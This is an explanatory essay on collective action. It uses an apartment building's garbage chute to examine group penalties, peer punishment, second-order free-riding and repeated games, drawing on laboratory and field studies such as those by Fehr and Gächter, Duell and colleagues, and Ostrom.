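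Contributions after the computer's checks give some support to the second effect. Groups that passed a check contributed more in the next round, while those that failed one contributed about as much as groups that had not been checked. Men and women also differed greatly where peer punishment was available. Under the group penalty, men contributed an average of 14.7 tokens and women 8.1, whereas women contributed more under individual penalties. Chapkovski had not set out to study this difference, and it may not recur, since it was found in so few groups.

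Earlier experiments that Chapkovski describes gave mixed results. In one by the political scientist Eric Dickson, one member of each group of five could punish the whole group. This briefly increased cooperation a little if the enforcer benefited from the others' contributions, and reduced it if the enforcer's interests were opposed to theirs. In another, by Fatas and colleagues, a randomly chosen member lost their share of the proceeds when the group contributed too little. Cooperation rose significantly, although participants considered the procedure unfair. The probability of exclusion rose with the number of violators, so one person's free-riding still increased the risk when others were free-riding too.

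### Why commitment changes the game

A group penalty has to be credible as well as large. If residents vote on a $50 charge only after the chute has jammed, the charge is no more credible than a manager's empty threat and deters nobody, because selfish residents would vote against charging themselves. If they adopt a rule beforehand that triggers the charge automatically, residents deciding what to do with their boxes know that a jam will lead to the charge.

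Duell, Mengel, Mohlin and Weidenholzer (2023) tested the difference this makes with a public goods game, played in groups of four for 50 rounds. In each round, every player either contributed all 20 of their tokens or kept them. Each contribution gave every member of the group 10 tokens, including the contributor, who therefore lost 10 tokens overall.

Players learned exactly how many people had contributed, but each signal they received about who had contributed was wrong 40 per cent of the time. This is imperfect monitoring. Residents of a building are in a similar position when they all know the chute is blocked and some of them suspect a particular family.

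In some treatments, players decided on punishment after seeing the contributions and signals, while in others they committed to a decision before contributing. Peer punishment took 15 tokens from the target and cost the punisher 5. Group punishment took 20 from everyone, including the player who chose it. A randomly drawn member's choice determined whether group punishment applied. In the commitment treatments, it applied automatically if anybody failed to contribute.

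| Type of punishment | Contribution rate in the last ten rounds without commitment | Contribution rate in the last ten rounds with commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Peer punishment | 28.7% | 49.7% |
| Group punishment | 29.7% | 66.3% |

Group punishment without commitment achieved barely more than peer punishment did. With commitment, the contribution rate more than doubled. The difference between the two forms of punishment when both had commitment, 66.3 against 49.7 per cent, is statistically less certain.

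A commitment to punish the whole group turns the public goods game into a *coordination game*, in which people do best by matching what they expect others to do. If the other three players contribute, a player who keeps their tokens gains 10 but loses 20 to the penalty, so contributing is better. If anyone else keeps theirs, the penalty applies regardless, and contributing only adds to the player's loss. So it is an equilibrium for everyone to contribute, and also for nobody to, as with the $50 charge.

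The small groups made the better equilibrium much easier to reach. If each of the other three players contributes with probability q, keeping the tokens adds 20 × q³ to a player's expected penalty. That increase exceeds the 10-token gain when q is above about 79 per cent. The threshold for the chute is 97.6 per cent, so a success rate from groups of four is weak evidence about a building of 100.

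Peer punishment cannot produce the same incentive when the signals are so poor. Suppose all three of the other players promise to punish anyone who appears not to have contributed. Each of them will then punish a free-rider 60 per cent of the time and a contributor 40 per cent of the time. Contributing therefore reduces the expected punishment by 20 per cent of 45 tokens, or 9 tokens, but costs 10. Players nevertheless contributed about half of the time. Peer punishment with commitment also destroyed more of the group's earnings than group punishment did, largely because players often punished contributors by mistake.

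In rounds when a committed group penalty was in force, contributions rose over the experiment and reached 94 per cent in the last round. This may have been because cooperative groups were more likely to choose the penalty. But a random draw decided whose choice counted, so Duell and colleagues could compare groups that had the same number of supporters but different outcomes. Where two or three of the four members had wanted the penalty, contributions were significantly higher if the draw put it into force. Where only one had wanted it, contributions did not clearly increase, and earnings were slightly lower, though the difference was not statistically significant.

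That result should worry a board that imposes a group charge on unwilling residents. Effort declined over time in an earlier experiment by Nalbantian and Schotter, where players had no say over a group penalty. The experiment by Duell and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the binding promise from the effect of the information it conveyed, because players with a committed penalty knew before contributing that it was in force. This may matter little for a building, since a charge written into the rules both binds the board and tells residents that the charge is in force.

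### Dormitories and co-ops

Many American colleges charge students collectively for damage to shared areas of their dormitories. Elon University's *Working Together to Reduce Costs* says that staff bill the person responsible if they know who it is, and otherwise bill every member of the community. The university calculates these charges at the end of the academic year and sends the bills over the summer. This delay weakens the link between conduct and cost, much as Abri's billing in arrears did.

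Under Rhodes College's *Common Area Damage*, resident assistants warn students that a charge is coming, which gives the culprit a chance to own up. The college says that residents should "feel motivated to hold each other accountable", but that depends on whether anyone finds it worthwhile to confront or report a neighbour. The college often uses standard fines and adds the cost of any outside contractor, so students may pay more than the damage costs to repair. It can also charge a hall's residents for damage outside the hall if staff can connect it to that hall.

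Group penalties are mostly split bills, and the financial incentive they create is small. If somebody on a floor of 30 students breaks a $150 window, each student pays $5, including the culprit. Licht reported in Grinnell College's student newspaper that the college drops the group charge if the culprit comes forward. In the window example, confessing would save the other 29 students a total of $145 and cost the culprit an extra $145. A considerate student might still confess, but a selfish one would have no financial reason to.

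Colleges disagree about how well the charges work. Elon University says the policy has reduced damage over time, but it publishes no figures, and its first reason for crediting the policy is the fall in damage itself. It also says that many residents have become more active in preventing damage and that in several buildings the people responsible have been identified. Joe Rolón, Grinnell's director of residential life, was more doubtful. He told Licht that even a small cost makes some students look after their halls, while others may not care.

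Damage could also have fallen because of better locks, more staff or a quieter group of students. A college could test whether group billing caused the drop by randomly choosing which halls to bill as a group, paying for damage in the others from general funds, and comparing repairs. None of the three colleges reports such a comparison, and the co-op in Jackson Heights tried its group charge on a single floor.

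Better evidence from outside the laboratory comes from fisheries, where regulators sometimes close a whole fishery for the season once the fleet exceeds a shared limit. Segerson's review cites a study of a North Pacific trawl fishery in which vessel owners had stronger incentives to manage their catch when regulators gave separate quotas to cooperatives instead of setting one limit for the whole fleet. Smaller groups do better in the chute calculation for a similar reason. But members of a fishing cooperative know whose boats are at sea and can organise to meet a limit, while residents who know one another only from the lift may have no way to do so. *The Use of Group-Level Approaches to Environmental and Natural Resource Policy* (Kotchen and Segerson, 2020) concludes that where group policies require coordination, their success depends on whether the group has or can create ways to coordinate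 and to enforce that coordination.

A co-op's group charge can also fail because shareholders don't expect to have to pay it. According to Habitat, they could refuse and argue their case in court if the board tried to evict them, or pay the $50 and sue to get it back. Courts are unlikely to uphold fines they consider unreasonable, so a board that charges everyone to avoid looking for the culprit may have trouble collecting the money.

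### Is it fair?

Group penalties can seem unfair because they punish people for something they didn't do. Most of Chapkovski's participants called the group penalty unfair. Some residents of a Grinnell dormitory said the same about community fines, and one resident, Charles Peppers, told Licht that the fines would disproportionately affect low-income students, who may not have money to spare for somebody else's mess. The homeowner in CooperatorNews' *One Man's Trash* also complained that the culprit might not have lived on the street, because contractors had been working in the neighbourhood with dumpsters and no supervision.

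One reply is that the neighbours are partly to blame because they could have stopped the culprit and did nothing. Another, which Chapkovski quotes from the legal scholar Levinson, is that group members may be "in an advantageous position to identify, monitor, and control responsible individuals", so punishing them can be justified by the results, whether or not they are to blame. Both replies are reasonable for a crew that works side by side, but they are much weaker for a chute, which residents mostly use alone. A resident who was at work when someone put a box down the chute on another floor had no better chance of stopping it than the manager did.

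A split bill is easier to defend, because somebody has to pay the plumber and the culprit is unknown, but this does not justify collecting $5,000 for $60 of damage. The argument for a charge that large must be that it will prevent most misuse and so rarely fall due. But if even 1 per cent of households slipped up each month, it would fall due in most months, and nearly all of the money would come from people who had followed the rule.

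A better answer is that people can consent to a group penalty. The players in the experiment by Duell and colleagues repeatedly chose to face one, knowing that they might pay for somebody else's free-riding. A building's residents could likewise vote for a charge before anyone had jammed the chute, and agreeing on it in advance would also make it more credible. Those who voted against it would still have to pay, though, and a tenant or a shareholder can't leave as easily as a student can leave an experiment.

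## Why neighbours may leave enforcement to one another

A resident who confronts or reports a neighbour for breaking a rule spends time and risks souring the relationship, while the whole building shares the benefit. Even residents who want the rule enforced may therefore leave the work to others, which is called second-order free-riding.

### The cost of speaking up

Suppose that confronting or reporting a neighbour costs a resident $10 in time and bad feeling. Each misuse this prevents saves the resident $0.60, their share of the $60 repair. A selfish resident therefore gains from speaking up only if it prevents at least 17 misuses. If the neighbour has one oversized box a month, the warning has to deter them for almost a year and a half. For the building as a whole, preventing a single misuse saves six times what the warning costs. So every resident wants someone to speak up, but would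 prefer that another resident do it.

*Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action* (Oliver, 1980) set out this problem formally. Olson had argued that large groups need rewards or penalties aimed at individuals, but he had not asked why anyone would provide them. Oliver pointed out that a person who rewards or punishes others to make them contribute is also providing a public good, and so is also tempted to leave that work to others. In her model, people punish only if they expect to gain more from the change in others' behaviour than they lose by punishing.

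Selfish neighbours sometimes enforce a rule that they break themselves, because enforcing it and obeying it have different costs. If putting a note under a neighbour's door takes 50 cents' worth of trouble and prevents one misuse, a selfish resident gains 10 cents by writing it. The same resident still gains $4.40 by forcing their own box down the chute. Heckathorn (1989), in *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, found that cooperation in enforcing a rule can be surprisingly robust compared with cooperation in obeying it. He concluded that hypocrisy may help collective action start.

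Oliver also compared the costs of rewards and punishments. If 95 of 100 households comply, paying each of them a $5 reward costs $475, whereas only five households would have to be penalised. If everyone complies, the only cost is keeping up the threat. But enforcers may then stop checking until misuse returns, as in the inspection game. Oliver saw this cycle in law enforcement and in the immunisation of schoolchildren.

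One remedy is to reward the enforcers. Oliver gives the example of workplace charity drives, where organisers thank business leaders with lunches and newspaper listings for getting their employees to give. But people may not reward enforcers of their own accord. Kiyonari and Barclay (2008), in *Cooperation in social dilemmas*, found that participants supported those who rewarded cooperators, but did not reward people who punished free-riders or penalise those who failed to punish. In 1986 the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi studied another remedy in the laboratory, in which participants could contribute to a fund that punished free-riders for them.

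### Can a group penalty make neighbours enforce the rule?

Group penalties might overcome neighbours' reluctance to speak up. Levinson argued in 2003 that they give the people best placed to control a wrongdoer a reason to do so. With the $50 monthly charge, a resident who stops the only misuse of the month saves $50.60 in return for $10 worth of trouble. With a charge of $6 for every misuse, speaking up is worth the trouble once it has prevented two misuses, compared with 17 when there is no group charge.

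A larger stake does not remove the temptation to let somebody else act. Suppose two residents see a neighbour carrying a box to the chute in a month when everyone else has complied. Either could stop the neighbour by speaking up, but each would rather the other did. If they cannot coordinate, then in the equilibrium where both behave alike, each stays silent 20 per cent of the time, so both stay silent about one time in 25. Adding witnesses makes it more likely that nobody speaks up. With ten, each stays silent 84 per cent of the time, and all of them stay silent about one time in six.

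Miceli (2013), in *Collective Responsibility*, describes an old English law that required villagers to raise a "hue and cry" after a robber and made them pay for the victim's loss if they failed to identify him. In a more recent American case, a court allowed a patient harmed during an operation to collect damages jointly from several health-care workers, who presumably knew which of them was responsible but would not testify against one another. The threat of joint liability gave each of them a reason to identify the person responsible.

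Residents who saw nothing at the chute have no such information to reveal. Miceli's model also assumes that the authority can name a group that certainly contains the offender. If a mover or a contractor might have jammed the chute, even the full list of 100 households might not include the offender. *Of Sinners and Scapegoats* (2023) adds that enforcers who punish groups tend to discount or ignore the harm to the members, even when they aim to deter wrongdoing.

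In articles published in 1988 and 1990, Heckathorn had already raised a different objection, that a group penalty may equally give people a reason to shield one another or resist the authority. For example, a board might charge all ten households on a floor $50 each whenever it finds garbage in their compactor room. A resident who finds a bag there could look for the culprit and have an unpleasant conversation, but carrying the bag to another floor takes a minute and saves the households $500 in total. The households could also agree not to tell the board about misuse it has not noticed, refuse as a group to pay, or vote for a new board.

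Residents' choice of response depends on how much each option would burden them and whether they think the board's rule is reasonable. *Dynamics and Stability of Collective Action Norms* reports computer simulations in which incentives to work for the common good led members to enforce norms that opposed it. In the simulations in *Collective Action, Rival Incentives, and the Emergence of Antisocial Norms*, peer influence supported official incentives under a broad range of conditions but worked against them under others. A research project described on Grantome gives the example of college students who support one another's drinking.

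These works make Heckathorn's objection plausible, but they do not measure how often neighbours shield a culprit. There is also little evidence for the more hopeful view. In Chapkovski's experiment, group penalties produced no more cooperation than individual ones, even when players could punish each other.

### People who pay to punish

The reporting calculation assumes that residents care only about their own money and effort. But Fehr and Gächter's *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (working paper 1999, journal article 2000) found that many people will pay to punish a free-rider even when they cannot expect to gain from it. In the experiment, 112 students played a public goods game in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and the marginal per capita return was 0.4.

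Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the punishment rounds, players saw what each group member had contributed and could then give any of them up to ten punishment points. Each point cut the recipient's earnings for that round by 10 per cent. One point cost the punisher one token, and ten points cost 30. Some players stayed in the same group for all ten rounds, while others joined a new, randomly chosen group each round.

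A selfish player has no reason to punish in the last round, because there is no future behaviour to influence. By backward induction, selfish players would not punish in earlier rounds either, and none would contribute. The table shows how many of their 20 tokens players contributed.

| Groups | All rounds, without punishment | All rounds, with punishment | Last round, without punishment | Last round, with punishment |
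|---|---|---|---|---|
| New group each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the fixed groups, 82.5 per cent of players contributed everything in the last round with punishment, while 53 per cent of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without it. Players mostly punished free-riders. Members of fixed groups who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, enough to cut their earnings for the round by about two thirds.

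Contributions jumped in the first round that allowed punishment, before anyone had been punished, so players apparently expected others to punish. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger. An angry person may carry out a threat even when doing so is against their own interest, which makes the threat credible.

Casari and Luini (2009), in *Cooperation under alternative punishment institutions*, found further evidence that people do not punish only to deter. In one version of their experiment, players could see how much others had already punished a group member before deciding whether to add to it. Someone who wanted only to deter free-riding would add nothing once others had punished enough. The players did not adjust their punishments in this way, which suggests they valued punishing in itself. People with this motive are less tempted to leave enforcement to others, but they may punish one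 free-rider far too much and another too little.

### Punishing the wrong people

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter reported in 2008 that some people punish those who cooperate, which weakens the incentive to contribute. Casari and Luini tested a safeguard against this with 240 students in Siena, who played in groups of five. Under the usual rule, any member could punish any other, while under an alternative rule a punishment took effect only if at least two members had chosen the same target.

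The two-person rule blocked more than 70 per cent of attempts to punish players who had contributed over 15 of their 20 tokens, but less than 10 per cent of attempts to punish those who had contributed nothing. Average contributions were 8.5 tokens under this rule and 4.5 under the usual one. Compared with the last round without punishment, earnings in the final round were 13 per cent higher under the two-person rule and 20 per cent lower under the usual one. The increase in contributions came mainly from two of the four sessions, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The rule would be hard to apply in a building because it would need two witnesses, and often there is not even one.

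A resident who confronts a neighbour in the corridor also risks retaliation, because the neighbour knows who confronted them. Fehr and Gächter's players were protected from this because they punished anonymously. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, allowed retaliation in an experiment with 336 students in York. Some students decided alone and others in teams of three. A punisher could give up one point to take three from another player, who could then retaliate at the same rate.

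In Kamei and Tabero's experiment, the opportunity to punish did not significantly increase contributions by individuals or teams. Players who had punished low contributors suffered about as much retaliation as those who had punished people who contributed at least the average. Judging by the teams' chat messages, anger and other emotions drove both punishment and retaliation. The experiment had no version in which players could punish but not retaliate, so it cannot show how much retaliation contributed to the lack of a significant increase. Earlier studies that Kamei and Tabero cite found that fear of retaliation discourages people from punishing.

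Oliver had warned of a longer-lasting effect. People who have been punished may come to dislike benefiting those who punished them, and so become less willing to cooperate in future. For example, a resident who has argued with a neighbour about a box may stop holding the lift for that neighbour and ignore their advice about the chute.

Mistakes about who is to blame are the most serious problem for a chute. Grechenig and colleagues (2010) and Ambrus and Greiner (2012) found that peer punishment can fail when players have unreliable information about what others contributed. Suppose that one of 100 households has jammed the chute, and that residents judge each household correctly nine times out of ten. They will probably suspect the culprit, but also about ten of the 99 innocent households. Only about one suspect in 12 is guilty, so if neighbours punish every suspect equally, innocent households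 bear over 90 per cent of the punishment.

As in the experiment by Duell and colleagues, mistakes about who misused the resource also weaken deterrence. If neighbours judge correctly nine times out of ten, misuse raises a household's chance of being suspected from 10 to 90 per cent. This adds only $4 to its expected punishment, slightly less than the $4.40 it gains. Most residents have far less evidence than they would need to judge this accurately.

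### When punishment leaves a group better off

Punishment can increase contributions and still leave a group poorer, because it costs both the punisher and the target. Alsobay and colleagues measured the overall effect by comparing otherwise identical games with and without punishment. They scored each group's earnings on a scale where 0 is what it would earn if nobody contributed and 1 is what it would earn if everyone did, with no spending on punishments or rewards.

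In the first set of experiments, punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of players' endowments but lowered the average earnings score from 0.71 to 0.63. In a second set, contributions rose from 74 to 82 per cent and the score fell from 0.72 to 0.68, although that fall was not quite statistically significant. The effect on earnings varied widely between combinations of rules. In the second set, punishment cut the score from 0.72 to 0.40 under one combination and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 under another.

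Communication was by far the best predictor of whether punishment would help. Groups that could chat may have been able to agree on what deserved punishment and avoid punishing the same person several times. Playing more rounds made punishment more effective only if players could communicate. Being able to reward others also helped, but the damage a punisher could do per coin spent made almost no difference to the predictions.

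When players' money started in the common fund, punishment worked better if they could withdraw any amount, but worse if they had to withdraw all or nothing. The all-or-nothing version is closer to the chute. However, Alsobay and colleagues found this pattern surprising and had no firm explanation for it, so it is only a weak reason for pessimism about buildings.

People are poor at predicting these effects intuitively. A statistical model fitted to the first set of experiments explained about half of the variation in group earnings in the second set when punishment was allowed. When 53 academics and 500 members of the public tried to predict the same results, their average forecasts were hardly better than assuming that every game would turn out the same. A board's confidence that its residents will police one another well is therefore weak evidence that they will.

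### Paying for an enforcer together

Residents can avoid confronting one another by paying somebody else to enforce the rule. But a household may then free-ride in a new way, by letting the others pay. In *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015) studied this problem with 238 students in Vienna, who played 50 rounds in groups of 12 to 14.

Before each round, players could sit out or join one of three games, which had no punishment, peer punishment, or a punishment fund. In each game, contributing cost one unit and gave the other players three units to share. In the fund game, players could also pay half a unit in advance towards punishment. Each free-rider then lost one unit for every person who had paid.

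In half of the groups, the fines applied only to players who contributed nothing to the common project. In the other half, they also applied to players who contributed to the project but not to the fund.

| Result | Fines only for not contributing to the project | Fines also for not paying into the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that settled on the fund | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Decisions in the fund game to pay into the fund | 5% | 99% |
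| All decisions in which players contributed to the project | 49% | 88% |

Most groups adopted the enforcement fund when it also penalised people who did not pay into it, even though the players were anonymous and could not talk. When people could leave paying to others without a penalty, almost nobody paid. Players learned mainly by copying whatever had earned others the most.

Second-order free-riding was just as visible in the peer-punishment game. In the groups where fines did not protect the fund, players contributed without punishing anyone in 62 per cent of decisions and punished in only 12 per cent. In the other groups, peer punishers earned an average of 3.8 units a round, compared with 4.8 for contributors who left the punishing to others. Even so, a few punishers kept free-riding in those peer-punishment games down to 16 per cent, so a rule can survive without everybody enforcing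 it.

People must pay into a fund even when nobody breaks the rule, so with full cooperation, players gained 1.5 units each in the fund game, compared with 2 in the peer-punishment game. But a fund makes it easy to see who has not paid. Under peer punishment, when everybody complies, nobody can tell which residents would confront a misuser.

The board or landlord of an apartment building can make every household pay for enforcement by adding the enforcer's wages to the service charge. Suppose a caretaker's extra hours cost $300 a month, or $3 for each of 100 households. Each misuse wastes $55, net of the effort it saves, so the extra hours are worth paying for if they prevent at least six misuses a month. If every household would otherwise force one box a month down the chute, ending misuse would leave each of them $52 better off after the $3 charge. Even selfish residents should vote for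 that, although none of them would spend $10 on confronting a neighbour.

The Vienna experiment left out several difficulties that residents of a building would face. The computer identified and fined every free-rider automatically, and nobody could bribe it or retaliate. A caretaker has to find the culprit, and may have as little incentive to search as the manager in the earlier example. If residents pay jointly for enforcement, they settle who bears the cost, but they still need evidence of who broke the rules.

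### An empty chute room

Peer punishment worked in Zurich because players knew exactly what each member of their small group had contributed, but neighbours rarely see how others use a chute. Suppose nine other households share a floor's chute room and each spends one minute a day there, at different times. Somebody else is then present for nine of the 960 minutes between 7 a.m. and 11 p.m., or just under 1 per cent of the time. Even if every witness reported the misuse and the board always collected its $200 fine, the expected penalty would be only about $1.90, which is less than the $4.40 gain. A careful misuser can also avoid witnesses by waiting until the room is empty.

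Residents can sometimes work out afterwards who was responsible, from an address label or because they saw a large box arrive. But seeing a delivery doesn't show what the household did with the packaging, and several neighbours may have bought furniture in the same week. Angry residents may then punish a family they already dislike.

Some conditions make enforcement easier. Residents can use meetings or a group chat to agree on a rule and offer to help anyone who can't carry a box downstairs. A manager can keep reports confidential to reduce the risk of retaliation, although the culprit may guess who reported them if only one neighbour was there. The board can also pay a caretaker to stay near the chute on move-in days, when the caretaker is much more likely to see misuse than on an ordinary day.

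## When repeated contact can sustain compliance

The households in the running example have so far acted as if each month were their last together. But most neighbours share a chute for years, so they can base their behaviour on what happened in earlier months. Even a selfish resident may then have a reason to comply without a fine, because misuse now could lead the neighbours to stop complying later.

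### What a resident stands to lose

Suppose each household has one awkward box a month. Every household complies until someone misuses the chute, and after that they all misuse it every month. Game theorists call this strategy a *grim trigger*. A resident who forces a box down gains $4.40 now, but from the next month on, everybody misuses the chute and each household is $55 a month worse off than under full compliance.

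How much that loss matters today depends on the resident's discount factor, δ, the weight they give to next month's money relative to this month's. It is below 1 because people are impatient and because they may have moved away by then. A loss of $55 every month from next month on is worth 55 × δ/(1 − δ) today. This is at least $4.40, so that complying pays, when

δ ≥ (b − c/N)/(c − c/N) = 4.40/59.40 ≈ 0.07.

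A resident therefore only has to value a dollar next month at seven or eight cents today. Someone who has a one-in-36 chance of leaving each month, and so expects to stay for three years, would value it at about 97 cents before allowing for impatience. The threat is also credible, because once everyone else misuses the chute, a selfish household does best to misuse it too.

The number of households in the building hardly matters to this calculation. The threshold is 0.007 with 13 households and never exceeds 0.084 with any number. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) argues more generally that if everyone sees what everyone does, there is no obvious reason for larger groups to find cooperation harder. He also calls such full visibility an extreme assumption for a large group.

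### Almost anything can be an equilibrium

The *folk theorem* generalises this result. If people are patient enough and can see what everybody did, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium, provided it leaves each person better off than the worst the others could do to them. The worst neighbours can do with a chute is misuse it every month, so any pattern that costs each household less than $55 a month qualifies.

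For example, ten households could misuse the chute every month while the other 90 comply. The misuse costs each complying household $6 a month, but it will keep complying if an eleventh misuser would end all compliance and its discount factor is at least 0.08. Even nine households could keep complying while 91 did not, if their discount factor was at least 0.92. Universal misuse also remains an equilibrium.

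Repeated contact therefore makes compliance possible for selfish people, but it doesn't make compliance likely. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) quote two of the field's leading theorists complaining that "the theory does not make sharp predictions".

The outcome depends largely on what residents expect. Suppose a resident with a discount factor of 0.97 thinks that each neighbour will either follow the grim trigger or always misuse the chute. A single neighbour who always misuses it is enough to end compliance. Complying in the first month is worth the effort only if the resident thinks each of the 99 others is at least 94 per cent likely to follow the grim trigger.

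### Accidents

People sometimes force a box into the chute because they mistakenly thought it would fit. If each household does so in 1 per cent of months, only 37 per cent of months are free of misuse, as in the group-charge example. Under the grim trigger, the first mistake ends compliance for good, on average after 1.6 months. The strategy is still an equilibrium for anyone with a discount factor above about 0.20, but the chute is nearly always blocked.

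In 1984, the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter studied a similar problem in cartels. Members agree to limit their output, but each sees only the market price, which may be low because somebody cheated or because demand was weak. In Green and Porter's model, a low price sets off a price war that lasts a fixed time, after which the firms return to the agreement. No firm cheats in this equilibrium, and the firms know it, but they still have to fight the price wars because cheating would otherwise be profitable.

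Residents could likewise stop complying for a limited time or overlook a few misuses. The table is based on the same rate of mistakes and on residents who care about future months almost as much as the present one.

| Misuses in a month that end compliance | How long everyone then misuses the chute | Expected future cost to a resident of one deliberate misuse | Average monthly loss per household |
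|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Forever | $32 | Close to $55 |
| 1 or more | One month | $12 | $22 |
| 3 or more | One month | $9 | $4.60 |
| 4 or more | One month | $3, too little to deter | $55 |
| 4 or more | Two months | $6 | $2.50 |

Forgiveness makes a huge difference, but it has a limit. If the punishment lasts one month, residents can overlook two misuses but not three, because a deliberate misuse would then trigger the punishment too rarely to deter anyone. Somebody also has to count the boxes, as with a charge for every misuse, and a residents' meeting seems unlikely to vote for a month of deliberate jamming.

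Larger groups fare much worse once there are accidents. In a building of 1,000 households, about ten mistakes happen in an ordinary month, and one deliberate misuse is hard to tell apart from them. Wolitzky describes a result that when groups reward and punish all their members alike, the discount factor has to approach 1 almost exponentially fast as the group grows. Punishing individuals requires less patience, but the group then needs information about individuals, and a blocked chute gives 100 households no more information than it gives ten.

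### People who are about to leave

A resident who is moving out tomorrow has no future in the building to protect. If households stay for three years on average, nearly three of the 100 leave each month, and only 6 per cent of months pass without a departure. If every departing household forced a box down, the rule that overlooks two misuses would break down in over 70 per cent of months.

The Abri leaseholder's complaint about people moving in and out fits this argument, and moving also produces more boxes than usual. Neighbours could agree to ignore misuse on moving days, but those are the days when the chute most needs protection. Newcomers may also not know that compliance depends on an unwritten understanding.

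### Repeated games in the laboratory

Experimenters imitate open-ended contact by randomly deciding after each round whether to run another. Most use the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 such studies, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. For one set of payoffs, they estimated how many people cooperate in the first round.

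| Chance of another round | Cooperation in a player's first game | Cooperation in a player's fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 81% |

Experienced players respond strongly to the prospect of meeting again, but beginners barely do. A household that has an awkward box only a few times a year may stay a beginner for a long time.

The theory also gets some support from games in which cooperation could not be an equilibrium. By the seventh game, only 14 per cent of players in them cooperated in the opening round, compared with 49 per cent in games where cooperation could be an equilibrium. Even in the latter, though, about half of players did not cooperate in that round. Cooperation was high only when it was worthwhile even for players with serious doubts about their partner. A building of 100 would not meet that condition if its residents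 needed to be 94 per cent sure of one another.

Noise reduces cooperation in these two-player games less than it would if players followed the grim trigger. In one experiment in the review, each player received a report of the other's choice that was wrong 10 per cent of the time. About as many players cooperated in the opening round as when the reports were always right. People adapt by waiting for a second or third report of defection before they retaliate, or by returning to cooperation afterwards. In a study by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, such strategies accounted for 47 per cent of play without noise and 74 per cent with it.

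Explaining the accidents may also help sustain compliance. In a small experiment by Feinberg and Snyder, with 16 participants, chance sometimes gave players the same low payoff that a cheating partner would have caused. Players cooperated 68 per cent of the time when they later learned which bad results were due to chance, and 21 per cent when they did not. A manager who knows that a contractor jammed the chute therefore has good reason to tell the residents.

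Cooperation is harder to sustain in anonymous groups. Duffy and Ochs had people play with a new, unidentified partner from their group in every round. In theory, fear of a chain reaction, in which each person who is cheated starts cheating others, could still deter cheating. But cooperation fell to about the level expected among strangers who meet once, in groups of both six and 14. Camera and Casari found stable cooperation in groups of four, but less cooperation in groups of 14. The payoffs in their experiment favoured cooperation even in a single meeting, so fear of a chain reaction may explain little of the small groups' success.

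The public goods game is closer than any of these games to the chute, where each misuse harms everybody a little. Lugovskyy and colleagues found that players in this game contributed no more when chance decided which round was last than when they knew in advance, although their contributions fell less towards the end.

### Shared bins and sign-up sheets

Italian data on household waste show that people may behave differently when a neighbour can work out what they did. In *It Wasn't Me! Visibility and Free Riding in Waste Sorting*, Bucciol, Montinari and Piovesan studied apartment buildings in six towns near Treviso from 2004 to 2008. Households paid a fee that rose each time collectors emptied their bin of unsorted waste, so careful recycling saved money. Where space was short, several households shared a bin and divided the fee.

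| Households sharing the bin | Estimated unsorted waste per household per day |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.88 litres |
| 2 | 1.29 litres |
| 3 to 6 | 4.65 litres |
| 7 or more | 5.50 litres |

Pairs of households that shared a bin produced less waste than households with their own bin. Diluted costs explain the increase when three or more households shared, but they should have made pairs more wasteful too. In a pair, any waste one household had not thrown away must have come from the other, and Bucciol and colleagues suggest that shame or fear of punishment made people careful.

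The towns did not assign the bins at random, and only 3 per cent of the observations come from bins with three or more users. The pattern did persist among households whose sharing arrangements changed during the study. But the figures measure the volume of the bins emptied, not their contents, so the result for pairs may instead reflect two households filling their bin more completely before putting it out.

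*Powering Up with Indirect Reciprocity in a Large-Scale Field Experiment* (2014) reports a similar effect of visibility in a randomised experiment in California. An electricity company asked 1,408 residents to let it turn down their air conditioning at times of peak demand, to help prevent blackouts. Residents could join by signing sheets posted in a shared area, usually by the mailboxes. When the sheets asked for names and unit numbers, 8.8 per cent joined, compared with 3.0 per cent when they asked only for a code.

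Putting names on the sheets had the most effect on people who were likely to stay. It raised participation from 2.4 to 9.9 per cent among owners, but only from 4.5 to 5.9 per cent among renters. Owners and renters differ in other ways, but the gap is what one would expect if people care more about their reputation among neighbours they will keep meeting. However, the sheets recorded a good deed, so the result may not apply to misuse such as jamming a chute, which leaves no signed record.

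### Talking, with and without penalties

Residents who cannot see one another's conduct can still talk about it. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested whether agreements help when no outsider enforces them. Players in groups of eight divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource whose return fell as the group put more into it. A group of selfish players would put 64 tokens into the shared resource, but the group would earn the most by putting in 36.

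*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) reports results for the version in which each player had 25 tokens and could therefore overuse the resource most.

| What players could do | Share of the maximum earnings | Share after the cost of fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% | – |
| Talk before every round | 62% | – |
| Fine one another, without talking | 39% | No gain left |
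| Talk once, then fine one another | 85% | 69% |
| Agree on a plan and their own fines | 93% | 90% |

Players who could talk but not penalise one another broke their agreements only 13 per cent of the time, although standard theory predicts that talking changes nothing because anyone can break a promise. They saw only the group's total, so they could scold a culprit but not identify one. One player complained that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon". Ostrom reports that such remarks often brought the culprit back into line.

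The fines required more information, because players had to see what each person had done. A building with an unwatched chute can therefore copy the talking but not the fining. Even so, a residents' meeting would probably achieve less than 62 per cent, because eight people who sit facing one another before every decision are under more pressure than 100 households, most of whom will not attend. The last row of the table also somewhat overstates how well self-made rules work, since it covers only the four groups out of six that agreed on any. The other two earned 56 per cent and may have been less cooperative from the start.

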